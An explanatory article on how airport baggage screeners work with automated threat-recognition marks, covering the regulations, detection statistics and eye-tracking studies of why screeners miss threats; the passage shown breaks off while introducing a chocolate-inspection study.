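# Eye tracking of airport baggage screeners using automated threat recognition

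## How are bags screened, and what does an automated mark tell the screener?

Airport baggage screening is the X-ray inspection of passengers' bags for bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items. An officer, called the screener, inspects the images and decides whether a bag needs a further check. On a growing number of machines, automated threat recognition software analyses the scan first and draws a mark, usually a coloured frame, around anything that resembles a threat. The screener then has to assess both the marked object and the rest of the bag.

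Researchers study that decision mostly by recording the screener's verdict and how long it took. Some also use eye tracking, in which a camera records which parts of the image the screener looked at, in what order and for how long. They can then distinguish a screener who never looked at a knife from one who looked at it and mistook it for a pen. Few experiments have combined eye tracking with automated marks, so much of the evidence about marks comes from verdicts alone.

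### From the belt to the verdict

A cabin bag passes through an X-ray machine, which displays an image on the screener's monitor. X-rays pass easily through cloth and poorly through steel, and the machine compares absorption at two energies to estimate roughly what each material is. The display conventionally shows organic matter in orange, metal in blue and materials between the two in green. Most explosives are organic and appear orange, but so do food, paper and many plastics, so colour alone does little to distinguish explosives from harmless items.

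According to CASRA, a Swiss research centre for security screening, older machines show a bag from one side, newer ones show it from two, and the most recent use computed tomography (CT) to build a three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate. In CT, the X-ray source circles the bag, as Scientific American explains. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US checkpoints, uses both CT and older X-ray machines for carry-on bags.

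The extra views help because the way an object lies affects how easy it is to recognise. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) lists three sources of difficulty that earlier research had identified: the orientation of the threat, the objects that overlap it, and the clutter and density of the bag. A knife lying flat shows its blade, but seen end-on it shrinks to a short line. A second view from about 90 degrees away gives the screener another chance to recognise it.

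Screeners decide within seconds, as Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) note in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. In an experiment by Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), reported in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, professional screeners had 15 seconds per image. European rules also limit continuous screening to about 20 minutes, followed by a break of at least ten minutes.

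If the screener judges the bag harmless, the passenger gets it back. Otherwise it goes to secondary screening, where another officer searches it by hand or uses explosives trace detection. Trace detection involves collecting particles from the bag's surfaces or contents and analysing them for explosive residue.

### What EDSCB and APIDS look for

Two kinds of software put marks on cabin-bag images. An explosives detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB) looks for material that could be explosive. An automated prohibited item detection system (APIDS) looks for objects such as guns and knives. CASRA describes the first as material-based and the second as shape-based.

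An explosives alarm may mark a suspicious substance or an item the machine cannot scan through. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), the equipment must raise an alarm when it detects explosive or chemical material, whatever its shape, position or orientation, or an item that prevents such material from being detected. The requirement applies only from a specified quantity upwards, so a smaller amount need not trigger an alarm.

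In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, red frames marked the suspect areas of the image. A frame shows the screener where to look, but it doesn't establish whether the object inside is a bomb, and it gives no information about the rest of the image.

An EDSCB is designed to detect explosives, so it can work correctly and still leave a bag with a knife in it unmarked. A screener who takes the missing mark as clearance for the whole bag may miss the knife.

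Leaving aside the harmless bag without a mark, which is most bags, four things can happen. The examples below assume an EDSCB.

| Outcome | What is in the bag | Where the mark is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct mark | A bomb inside a radio | On the bomb |
| False alarm | A block of marzipan, no threat | On the marzipan |
| Miscue | A block of marzipan and, in a side pocket, a knife | On the marzipan |
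| Automation miss | A bomb inside a radio | Nowhere |

A false alarm and a miscue can look identical on screen. In both, the screener sees a frame around a harmless item, such as marzipan, and may correctly dismiss it. After a false alarm the bag contains no threat, but in a miscue it also contains an unmarked one, such as a knife, that the screener still has to find. For the screener, the unmarked knife is also an automation miss, even though explosives detectors aren't designed to find knives.

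### How good is the software?

Any detector, human or machine, has a hit rate, which is the percentage of threats it detects, and a false-alarm rate, which is the percentage of harmless bags it treats as containing a threat. Neither rate means much without the other, since a machine that marked every bag would have a hit rate of 100 per cent.

For two-view EDSCB, Huegli and colleagues give a software hit rate of 75 to 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 6 to 20 per cent. These figures come from a 2018 paper by Hättenschwiler and colleagues and should not be read as the performance of the CT machines that airports have bought since. Official lists of tested equipment do not provide newer figures. The European list for APIDS, for example, gives the standard each configuration met but no detection rates.

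Signal detection theory, the standard way of analysing such numbers, separates sensitivity from the response criterion, both of which affect the hit rate. As Sterchi and colleagues explain, each bag produces some amount of evidence for a threat. Bags with threats tend to produce more than harmless ones, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the distributions lie, and therefore how well the detector can tell threats from harmless things. The response criterion is the amount of evidence at which the detector switches from "no threat" to "threat". A liberal criterion sets this threshold low, which produces more hits but also more false alarms than a conservative one.

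The most common measure of sensitivity is d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations. At one end of the published EDSCB range, a system with 90 per cent hits and 20 per cent false alarms has a d′ of about 2.1. At the other end, a system with 75 per cent hits and 6 per cent false alarms has a d′ of about 2.2. These pairings of hit and false alarm rates are assumed, not given in the source. If they are right, the system that catches more bombs is no better at distinguishing them from harmless items, and its makers or operators have just set it to raise an alarm more readily.

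For human screeners d′ has a known flaw. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 professional screeners inspect bags first normally and then with instructions to call "threat" more readily. Their ability should not have changed, yet d′ fell. The likely reason is that threats differ a lot in difficulty, so the evidence from bags with threats is more spread out than the evidence from harmless bags, whereas d′ assumes equal spread. An alternative measure allows for the difference:

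d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

s is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with threats. With s set to 0.6, d_a stayed constant when the screeners changed their criterion. A second experiment with 124 screeners gave an s of 0.5, and the paper recommends reporting d_a with that value alongside d′. If a study reports only d′, a change in screeners' willingness to call "threat" can therefore look like a change in skill.

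### Prevalence, and what a mark is worth

The chance that a mark is right also depends on the prevalence, which is the share of bags that contain a threat. In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, each screener judged 534 test images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife, a prevalence of 24 per cent. The simulated EDSCB marked 48 of the 64 bombs and also put 32 marks on harmless objects, so 60 per cent of its marks were right.

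Bombs are far rarer at real checkpoints than they were in the experiment. If, for illustration, one bag in a million contained a bomb, software with the same hit rate and the same 7 per cent false-alarm rate would mark about 70,000 harmless bags for every bomb that came through, and would miss one bomb in four. Nearly all the marks a screener saw would therefore be false alarms.

In one of the three experimental groups, a bag without a mark was less likely to contain a bomb but no less likely to contain a knife. All the wrong marks in this group fell on bags without any threat, which left 454 unmarked images. Bombs were in 3.5 per cent of these, compared with 12 per cent of the full set. Guns and knives were in 14 per cent of the unmarked images, also compared with 12 per cent of the full set.

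Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise go months or years without seeing one, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of threats into the images of real passengers' bags. The screener responds as if the threat were real and then gets feedback. Screeners see threats more often as a result, and the airport can measure each screener's hit rate on these projected threats. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before screening again.

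At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected 88 per cent of the projected threats. That figure probably overstates their skill a little, because a screener can learn to spot a badly inserted image without getting better at finding weapons. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they found that 34 per cent had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 per cent of the images with threats projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8 per cent of those with threats projected onto actual baggage.

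### Who resolves a mark, and under which rules?

An airport can handle marks in two ways. With on-screen alarm resolution, the screener inspects the marked area and may dismiss the mark. With automatic referral (which the research papers call "automated decision"), every marked bag goes to secondary screening whatever the screener thinks of it. Automatic referral therefore adds a further check for every false alarm, and 6 to 20 per cent of harmless bags trigger one. Huegli and colleagues say this burden on checkpoints is why some countries still let screeners dismiss EDSCB marks.

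In the European Union, whether a screener may dismiss an automated mark on screen now depends on the kind of mark. Under the 2023 regulation, a bag that triggers an EDSCB alarm must be screened again by an additional method, so referral is in effect automatic. APIDS alarms need only be resolved "to the satisfaction of the screener", which allows the screener to dismiss them on screen. Screeners may also dismiss alarms from explosives detection equipment that an airport installed before 1 July 2023 and uses without APIDS, unless the identity of the object is unclear. If the airport adds APIDS to such a machine, screeners may no longer dismiss its explosives alarms on screen.

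Under the same regulation, either a screener must view each image from explosives detection equipment or APIDS software must analyse it. On that wording, a bag without any alarm could pass with no human looking at its image. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) already allowed "auto clear software" as an alternative to viewing by a screener. It allowed this for plain X-ray machines too, where the 2023 text requires a person. Amendments in May 2025 and February 2026 did not change these provisions.

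Few APIDS products have been approved so far. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) runs the laboratory tests used for EU approval, though ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* leaves the approval itself to the authorities. ECAC's (2026) list from late July 2026 includes software from two developers that meets Standard 1 for APIDS. SeeTrue's entry dates from January 2026 and Smiths Detection's from April, and both run on CT machines. The equivalent list for EDSCB, which ECAC (2026) also updated that month, is 32 pages long. Officially tested marks for guns and knives are therefore very new in Europe, while marks for explosives are well established.

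Even for explosives, regulators can restrict a machine after it has passed its test. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024) found that approved C3-standard machines, which screen bags with liquids and laptops left inside, needed better performance, and limited them to liquid containers of up to 100 ml. The airport association ACI EUROPE reported that the EU lifted this limit for Smiths Detection equipment in July 2025, after the equipment was recertified.

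The United Kingdom has removed the chapter on passengers and cabin baggage from its retained version of the EU regulation, so the EU wording on alarms is not evidence of British practice. The Department for Transport's *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* sets out three standards, C1, C2 and C3. C1 equipment is approved for use in airports, while C2 and C3 equipment needs special approval.

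In the United States, marks for weapons are even more recent. In April 2024 TSA's administrator told Congress that the agency wanted AI to help officers find prohibited items but had not yet rolled it out, according to Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* (2024). *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), a US government paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, describes an Automated Prohibited Item Detection algorithm for carry-on bags. The stated aim is to let officers "focus on alarmed bags", with humans overseeing complex or ambiguous cases. The paper covers current and planned uses together and does not give the number of checkpoints that have the software.

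## How can eye tracking show why a threat was missed?

A screener can miss a knife by never looking at it or by looking at it and mistaking it for a pen. A hit rate doesn't distinguish these two kinds of miss, but they may need different remedies. Marking the knife could help a screener who would never have looked there, but it may do less for one who mistakes the knife for a pen and still has to be convinced that it is a blade. Eye tracking can separate the two cases if researchers can establish where the screener looked and agree on what counts as looking at the threat.

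### From eye position to fixations

In the gaze experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, a camera-based tracker attached to the screen recorded each screener's gaze 120 times a second. Each screener first followed a dot to nine positions so that the software could match eye position to a place on the screen. The tracker was accurate to about 0.5 degrees of visual angle, which is about 0.6 cm on the screen at a viewing distance of 70 cm.

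The eyes take in detail mainly during fixations, the pauses between quick jumps called saccades. Software needs a rule to tell the two apart. *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, 2004) counted a movement as a saccade if it covered more than 0.2° and either reached 30° per second or accelerated sharply enough. *Is that a gun?* (Liu, Gale and colleagues) instead grouped gaze positions into a fixation if they stayed within a radius of 2.5° for a minimum time. A single fixation under the second rule could include several small movements that the first would count as saccades, so fixation counts from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

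### Drawing a region around the threat

Researchers relate fixations to the threat by drawing a region around it, called an area of interest. Time to first fixation is the time from when the image appears until a fixation first falls inside that region. Dwell time is the total time the eyes spend there. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) compares how long screeners fixate on threats with and without automated marks.

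Researchers can also estimate how much of the whole bag a screener inspected by drawing a circle around every fixation and adding up the area inside the circles. The result depends heavily on the size of the circle, so a coverage figure means little without the radius. The sharpest vision spans only about 1.2°, but people take in some information from further out. *Is that a gun?* uses a radius of 2.5°, a typical estimate of the useful field of view in medical imaging. A circle of that radius fills about a tenth of the largest bag images that McCarley and colleagues used, while one with a radius of 1° fills less than 2 per cent.

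The size of the region around the threat matters just as much. In the study by Sterchi and colleagues, a screening expert drew the region by hand. Liu and colleagues followed the outline of the threat and added a margin of 1 cm, or roughly 1°, to allow for the span of sharp vision and a tracker error of 0.5 to 0.7°. McCarley and colleagues drew a rectangle around the knife and included everything within 2° of it. For their longest knife, that region was about a quarter the size of the largest bag image, so an observer examining a hair dryer next to the knife could easily count as having fixated the knife. Some scanning errors will look like recognition errors if the region is too large, and the reverse happens if it is too small.

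### Scanning errors and recognition errors

Missing the threat is a scanning error if the screener never fixated inside the region, and a recognition error if they fixated there at least once.

The distinction comes from radiology. Kundel and Nodine tracked the gaze of radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, and counted a nodule as fixated if the gaze came within 2.8° of it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that about 30 per cent of the errors were failures to look at the nodule. Kundel and Nodine divided the rest by how long the radiologist had fixated the nodule. In 25 per cent of errors, the fixation lasted less than 600 milliseconds, and they assumed that the nodule had never stood out from its background. In the other 45 per cent, the fixation was longer, and they assumed that the radiologist had noticed the nodule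 but judged it wrongly, a "decision error".

That time limit is a convention. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, a study of people checking aircraft engine blades, gives common thresholds of 600 to 1,000 milliseconds. Sterchi and colleagues doubt that the further split is possible or useful.

*Is that a gun?* gives some reason to share that doubt. Ten people with no experience of X-ray images searched 50 bags for as long as they liked. They looked at the threats they missed for an average of 5.9 seconds and the threats they detected for 5.8 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 600-millisecond rule would class the average miss as a decision error, meaning that the observer recognised the threat but misjudged it. It seems more likely that these novices didn't know what a bomb looks like in an X-ray image. Counting every miss after a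 fixation as a recognition error avoids having to guess whether the observer recognised the threat.

The share of misses due to each type of error in chest X-rays also can't be assumed to apply to bags. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* reviews studies of people who found one target and then missed another. Very few of those misses were scanning errors in one set of chest X-rays, but scanning errors were the largest group (38 per cent) in a search for faint letters.

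### Splitting the hit rate

The screener's hit rate depends on how often the eyes reach the threat and on how often the screener then detects it. It also includes threats that the screener detects without fixating them:

hit rate = P(fixated) × P(detected if fixated) + P(not fixated) × P(detected if not fixated)

P stands for probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screener fixates 90 per cent of threats, detects 85 per cent of those, and detects 10 per cent of the threats that the eyes never reach:

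0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.775

Now suppose that something draws the screener's eyes elsewhere, so that they reach only 80 per cent of threats:

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.70

The same fall would occur if the screener still fixated 90 per cent of threats but detected only about 76.7 per cent of those:

0.90 × 0.767 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.70

An airport that recorded only verdicts would see the hit rate drop from 77.5 to 70 per cent whether a screener's scanning or recognition got worse, and could not tell which had happened. With gaze data it could, because 18 of the 30 misses in every 100 threats would be scanning errors if scanning got worse, compared with 9 if recognition did.

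The number of hits lost when screeners fixate fewer threats depends on how much more often they detect threats they fixate than threats they don't. Here the difference is 75 percentage points, so fixating ten fewer threats in every hundred means 7.5 fewer hits. The loss is smaller if a screener can detect many threats out of the corner of the eye.

### What changes with practice, time and caution

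McCarley and colleagues measured every part of this formula in 2004, using images without automated marks. Sixteen young adults, none of them professional screeners, searched for knives in five sessions of 300 images each. One image in five contained a knife, and the observers got feedback after every response. Each observer looked for the same four knives in the first four sessions and for four unfamiliar knives in the fifth.

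| Measure | Session 1 | Session 4 | Session 5 (new knives) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observers' hit rate | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| Knives fixated | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Detected if fixated | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Detected if not fixated | 54% | 61% | 56% |
| Observers' false-alarm rate | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Saccades before first fixating the knife | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Time to clear a harmless bag | 3.9 s | 2.1 s | 2.5 s |

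Between sessions 1 and 4, practice made the observers better at recognising a knife once they had looked at it. The changes in the share of knives they looked at, and in detection without fixation, were small enough to be due to chance. If only detection after fixation had changed, the formula would give a hit rate of 78 per cent, which accounts for most of the actual gain. Recognition errors fell from 54 to 38 per cent of all misses.

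The observers did reach the knife sooner and with fewer saccades. McCarley and colleagues attribute this to less redundant scanning rather than better guidance of the eyes towards knives, since the observers also became faster on harmless bags. They advised training screeners to recognise a wide variety of threats rather than trying to change how they scan. Detection after fixation fell from 89 to 85 per cent when new knives appeared, which supports training with varied threats. The drop might be larger in practice, since the observers expected new knives and were still looking for knives.

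The most surprising result in the table is that observers detected more than half of the knives they never fixated, compared with 10 per cent in the invented example. Guessing can't explain much of that, because they called "threat" on only about one harmless bag in twenty. They must have seen many of the knives in peripheral vision, from more than 2° away. All the knives lay flat to the viewer, which probably helped. The knives that needed no fixation may also have been the easiest ones, so we can't conclude that a screener has an even chance of detecting any given knife without looking at it.

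Practice mainly helped observers detect threats they had fixated, but time pressure affects other parts of the formula. In another simulated baggage search, with no working US screeners among the participants, researchers asked observers to put either speed or accuracy first. When speed came first, observers made fewer and briefer fixations, more often failed to fixate the threat, and detected fewer of the threats they had not fixated. Once they did fixate a threat, they were about as likely to detect it as when accuracy came first.

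Sterchi and colleagues asked professional screeners to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Of the 31 screeners, 21 became readier to call "threat". Their hit rate rose from 79 to 90 per cent for threats familiar from training and from 58 to 71 per cent for unfamiliar ones. Their average time on harmless bags that they judged correctly rose from 6.8 to 11.2 seconds, but there was no sign that they looked in more places, as the share of threats they fixated stayed between 71 and 74 per cent. The extra hits seem to have come from a greater readiness to reject a bag, which also raised their false-alarm rate from 9 to 25 per cent.

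Only 18 of these screeners provided usable gaze data, and they differed widely from one another, so the experiment could have missed a small change in scanning. The results also add to the evidence that screeners can detect threats without fixating them. Under the cautious instruction, screeners detected 90 per cent of familiar threats but fixated only 74 per cent. The two percentages come from slightly different samples, but they imply that at least about 16 of every 100 familiar threats were detected without a recorded fixation.

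### Screeners compared with novices

Experiments comparing professionals with untrained people suggest that experience helps people both look at threats sooner and recognise them. Liu, Gale and Song (2007), in *Detection of terrorist threats in air passenger luggage*, recorded the eye movements of screeners and novices as they searched 30 X-ray images for guns, knives and improvised bombs. The screeners were faster and more accurate than the novices. They looked at the threats sooner and, once they had, were significantly more likely to detect them.

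Bombs were the exception, because both groups missed most of them, usually by misinterpreting what they had looked at. The screeners and novices also initially looked at equally eye-catching parts of the image, so experience had not changed what first attracted the screeners' eyes. The results predate the CT machines and explosives detectors now in use, but they suggest that directing someone's gaze to a bomb may not be enough for them to recognize it.

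The novices in *Is that a gun?* had a similar problem. Their eyes reached bombs after 0.8 seconds on average, compared with 1.7 seconds for guns and knives, and then stayed on the bombs nearly twice as long. With unlimited time, they rarely failed to look at a threat (about 10 of 200 cases, judging by the statistics, compared with nearly a third of the knives in the faster search by McCarley and colleagues). The novices often made errors because of the object's angle. They made one error in 20 verdicts on guns seen from the side, and eight in 20 on guns pointing towards them.

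*Visual Search in Airport-Security Screening* found that screeners' accuracy was 28.7 per cent higher than students' and attributed the difference to experience, not the number of fixations. In *Improving the performance of airport luggage inspection*, Liu (2008) found that showing novices images of threats raised their hit rate but did not make their scanning more efficient. McCarley and colleagues' observers did become more efficient, possibly because they practised the search itself for four sessions. QUT (2024), an Australian university, has since reported on the gaze of airport screeners at four levels of experience, from beginner to expert.

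Some conditions make both kinds of error more common. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews laboratory studies in which people searching for rarer targets fixated fewer objects, reached the target later and were less likely to detect it after fixating it. In Donnelly and colleagues' own experiments, overlap between objects also increased both kinds of error. When the overlapping objects were transparent, as they are in an X-ray image, people also took longer, probably because they had to work out which edges belonged to which object.

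Searching for explosives and weapons together is also harder because the display shows them in different colours. According to Donnelly and colleagues, people who search for two colours at once look at objects of the wrong colour more often than people who search for one. Those fixations take up time, and a screener has only a few seconds for the whole bag.

### When a hit is credited for the wrong object

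A screener can score a hit in the airport's records without identifying the threat. Threat image projection counts a hit whenever the screener rejects a bag with a projected threat in it, even if a different object prompted the rejection. For example, the screener might have rejected the bag because of a hair dryer and never noticed the projected knife.

*Research on the Use of Eye-Tracking in Marking Prohibited Items* (Kierzkowski, Kisiel and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by asking ten operators near the end of their training to mark the object they considered prohibited. Each operator inspected 100 images, 30 of which contained a threat. The usual scoring method counted 255 hits out of a possible 300, but in 20 of those cases the operator had marked something other than the threat, so the group failed to identify 65 threats rather than 45.

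The usual score was correct for only one of the ten operators. For the others it was 3 to 13 percentage points too high, and the average error across the group was 7 points. These errors also changed which operators looked best. One operator was credited with 29 hits but had identified only 25 threats, while another was credited with 28 and had identified all 28.

These accidental hits also affect the gaze formula. If a screener rejects a bag because of the hair dryer without looking at the knife, the hit raises the apparent rate of detection without fixation. This error is likely to be larger when people call "threat" more readily. It should have been small for McCarley's observers, whose false-alarm rate was about 5 per cent, and larger for Sterchi's screeners when they were rejecting a quarter of harmless bags, so some of the hits without a fixation in that condition may have been accidental.

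The usual score is still useful to an airport. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners inspected at a European airport over four years. Screeners' hit rates on these images predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. About 100 projected threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. That is the usual minimum for a first indication, while decisions with consequences for an individual call for at least 0.8. Both this evidence and the 7-point error that Kierzkowski and colleagues found among beginners come from screeners' verdicts, and neither study used gaze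 to establish whether a screener had identified the threat.

Kierzkowski and colleagues propose checking for that purpose whether the operator is looking at the projected threat when pressing the button. So far they have tested only the tracker's accuracy. Thirty people looked at 170 points spread over two 19-inch monitors, arranged like those of a two-view X-ray machine. The average error at each point ranged from 41 to 106 pixels, or roughly 1 to 2.5 cm. The largest single error was 175 pixels, more than 4 cm, and some prohibited items are smaller than that on screen. The paper presents as proven that eye tracking can make screeners' assessments significantly more accurate, but the experiment doesn't show this, because it did not use gaze to correct anyone's score.

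### What a fixation leaves uncertain

Tracker error matters more in a crowded bag than on a plain screen. If a knife lies 1 cm from a phone charger, an error of 2 cm can make the tracker record a look at the knife as a look at the charger, or the reverse. Widening the region around the knife captures more of the looks at it, but also includes more of the charger. Some people are also hard to track. Sterchi and colleagues excluded three screeners from the gaze analysis because the tracker recorded no fixations or no saccades in 24 to 73 per cent of their trials.

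Even a perfectly accurate eye tracker records where the eyes point, not what the person is attending to. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* discusses drivers who look towards a motorcyclist at an intersection and still fail to respond. This can happen because the person didn't attend for long enough to identify the object, or because its surroundings were too crowded for them to make it out. A baggage study would count both as recognition errors, along with cases where a screener examines a knife carefully but mistakes it for a pen.

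This may be one reason showing people their own gaze has helped little. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* points out that such feedback assumes people will detect a target if they examine it, which is often untrue when targets are rare. In Liu's thesis, circling the areas of a bag that an observer had looked at for more than a second did not significantly improve detection either.

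Peripheral vision creates the opposite uncertainty, because a screener may notice a shape from several degrees away, decide that it is harmless and never look at it directly. The gaze record would show a scanning error, although the screener had noticed the object and misjudged it. The distance at which this can happen depends on the object. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), in *Errors in visual search*, had students look for a T among Ls and argued that a fixation 2° away might be enough to identify a high-contrast T but not a faint one. They therefore measured how close the nearest fixation came to each missed target instead of using a fixed boundary. Baggage researchers could do the same, since a steel blade stands out far more than a thin sheet of explosive.

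Machines with two views show the same threat twice. If a screener fixates a knife only in the view that shows it end-on, a study that accepts a fixation in either view will record a recognition error, even though the screener never looked at the blade in the other view. Researchers therefore need a separate region of interest, and preferably a separate result, for each view. In 2019, Donnelly and colleagues knew of only one study, then unpublished, of how screeners move their eyes between the two views. CT is even harder to analyze because the threat changes shape and position whenever the screener rotates the image of the bag, so the region has to move with it.

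## Do marks draw the eyes away from the rest of the bag?

Marks probably do draw the eyes away from the rest of the bag, at least when time is short, but most of the evidence comes from studies using chocolate bars and mammograms. No published study seems to compare how much of a bag's unmarked area screeners look at with and without a mark. One experiment on bag images recorded gaze but reported how long people looked at the threat itself. Another measured how much of the image people searched, but it tracked a computer mouse instead of their eyes.

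A screener can look longer at a marked object without looking less at the rest of the bag. In a hypothetical case, a screener spends five seconds on a bag, including one on a radio, and a mark on the radio raises that one second to two. If the screener still decides after five seconds, the rest of the bag gets three seconds instead of four, but if the screener takes six seconds, it still gets four. The time spent on the radio is the same either way, so researchers have to measure the search of the unmarked area directly.

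### Gaze recordings with marked bags

*Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (Goh, 2005) compared two automated aids in a luggage-screening task. One drew a green circle around the suspect part of the image, and the other drew a green border around the whole image, which indicated that there was a threat but not where. Each aid had a more reliable and a less reliable version. Participants did one session with their aid and then one without it, while a control group did both unaided.

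People with the circle inspected the threat for longer than people with the border, and relied on their aid more appropriately. Making the circle more reliable improved their performance, but making the border more reliable made little difference. In the second session, participants who had used an aid did better than the control group, and those who had used the more reliable circle gained most. Goh suggests that looking longer at marked threats helped participants recognise threats later. That fits McCarley and colleagues' finding that practice mainly improves recognition.

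These results don't establish what happened to the rest of the bag. The gaze result compares the circle with the border, not with an unaided search. People may have spent the extra time on the threat because the circle led them to it sooner, leaving more time to examine it, or because they took longer overall. Goh raises the risk of "attentional tunnelling", in which people concentrate on the marked spot and neglect everything else, but the summary of results gives no figure for unmarked areas. Such neglect does no harm if the circle is on the bag's only threat, but it matters if the circle is on the wrong object.

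CASRA's 2025 experiment on fixation times with and without APIDS marks is much closer to current airport practice, since it studied airport security officers analysing images of cabin bags. In July 2026 CASRA was still saying it would share the findings once it had finished the analysis, and no results seem to have appeared elsewhere. Fixation times on threats would show whether Goh's result holds for professionals, but not whether marks draw their eyes away from unmarked areas. To show that, CASRA would also need to report how much of the rest of the image the officers inspected, ideally in bags with an unmarked threat.

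There is little other evidence on this question. Donnelly and colleagues' 2019 review of fifteen years of eye-movement research on baggage screening has no section on automated marks. Newer experiments with marks often don't record gaze. For example, Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 graduate students search simulated subway baggage in which red rectangles marked suspect items, and measured their sensitivity, response times and trust. Response times are a poor substitute for gaze, because a student who took five seconds might have looked only at the rectangle or mostly at the rest of the bag.

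### Coverage measured with a mouse

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how much of a bag image people search, without using an eye tracker. Their 45 participants, all novices, looked for guns and knives in greyscale X-ray images. Each image appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then went grey. To see it again, participants had to use the mouse to move a window that uncovered only about 6 per cent of the image at a time. The researchers recorded how much of the image each participant had uncovered before deciding.

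One group had 5 seconds per image and the other had 10. Everyone did half of the 240 trials with a simulated automated aid and half without. With the aid, a coloured circle appeared for half a second before the image, red for "threat" and green for "no threat". A frame of the same colour then surrounded the whole image during the search.

The aid's verdict was right for 85 per cent of images. In each block of 60 images, 30 of which contained a threat, it raised eight false alarms and missed one threat. A green verdict was therefore right 22 times out of 23, and a red one 29 times out of 37. Trusting a green verdict was sensible, although the participants didn't know these figures.

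Participants searched less of the harmless bags when they had the aid. Averaged over all conditions, they uncovered 47 per cent of the image when there was no threat and 27 per cent when there was one, because they could stop once they had found it. They uncovered 22 percentage points more of the image for harmless bags than for bags with a threat when they had no aid, and 18 points more when they had it. If the aid did not change the search of bags with threats, it reduced the search of harmless bags by about 4 percentage points, which is a relative reduction of a little under a tenth. One participant did not search any harmless bags while the aid was on.

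The gap was 23 points for the group with 10 seconds and 17 points for the group with 5. Rieger and colleagues had expected that hurried participants might rely more on the aid, but found no sign of this. Participants also performed no better with the aid, judging 86 per cent of images correctly with it and 88 per cent without it. The aid did not reliably change their sensitivity, measured as d_a, but it made them more willing to call "threat".

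The results for harmless bags combine the 22 bags per block that got a green verdict with the eight that got a red one. The green verdicts probably caused the shorter searches, since a red frame gives people a reason to keep looking, but the averages can't confirm this.

A mouse window measures coverage by recording which parts of the image a person chose to inspect, but it doesn't record where the person looked within the window. It also removes peripheral vision during the search, which is a substantial change because observers in McCarley's experiment detected more than half of the knives they never fixated. A person who can see the whole image may rule out a corner from several degrees away, but Rieger's participants had to drag the window to it.

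Moving a mouse is also slower than moving the eyes, so people may give up on the last part of a bag sooner. The percentages themselves mean little because the image included empty background around the bag, but Rieger and colleagues point out that the differences between conditions are informative.

A verdict on the whole bag, such as a green frame, also differs from a mark on one place because it gives the screener a reason to stop searching but no reason to prefer one part of the bag. A frame around a radio gives the screener somewhere to look first, and after dismissing the radio the screener has to decide whether to keep searching. Rieger and colleagues' experiment is therefore evidence that people stop earlier when they have a verdict, but it doesn't test whether a mark draws the eyes to one place at the expense of others.

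The experiment did contain one clue about location, unrelated to the aid. In each half, 70 per cent of the threats were in the same quarter of the image. Participants learned this, and uncovered 26 per cent of the image when the threat was in the usual quarter and 30 per cent when it was elsewhere. With 5 seconds per image, they were also 4.8 percentage points less accurate when the threat was elsewhere, but with 10 seconds there was no difference in accuracy. Expecting the threat in one place seems to have harmed the search of other places only when people were short of time. A mark on a single object is a much more specific clue than a quarter of the image, so its effect could well be larger.

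### Eye movements around a misplaced mark

The measurements missing for baggage have been made in a study of chocolate inspection. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) tracked the eyes of people inspecting images of a mould that held 81 chocolate bars. Participants had 5 seconds to decide whether one of the bars had a small defect, and two-thirds of the images showed one. Before each image, they read a simulated AI system's verdict on the whole mould. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed defect whenever the verdict was "faulty".

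The researchers sometimes put the box on an intact bar when the defect was elsewhere, the equivalent of a miscue on a bag. Thirty people took part in the first experiment and another 30 in the second, which used only fractures, the hardest defects to see. The table compares searches with the verdict alone and searches with both the verdict and the box. The "rest of the mould" excludes the defect and the place the box marked.

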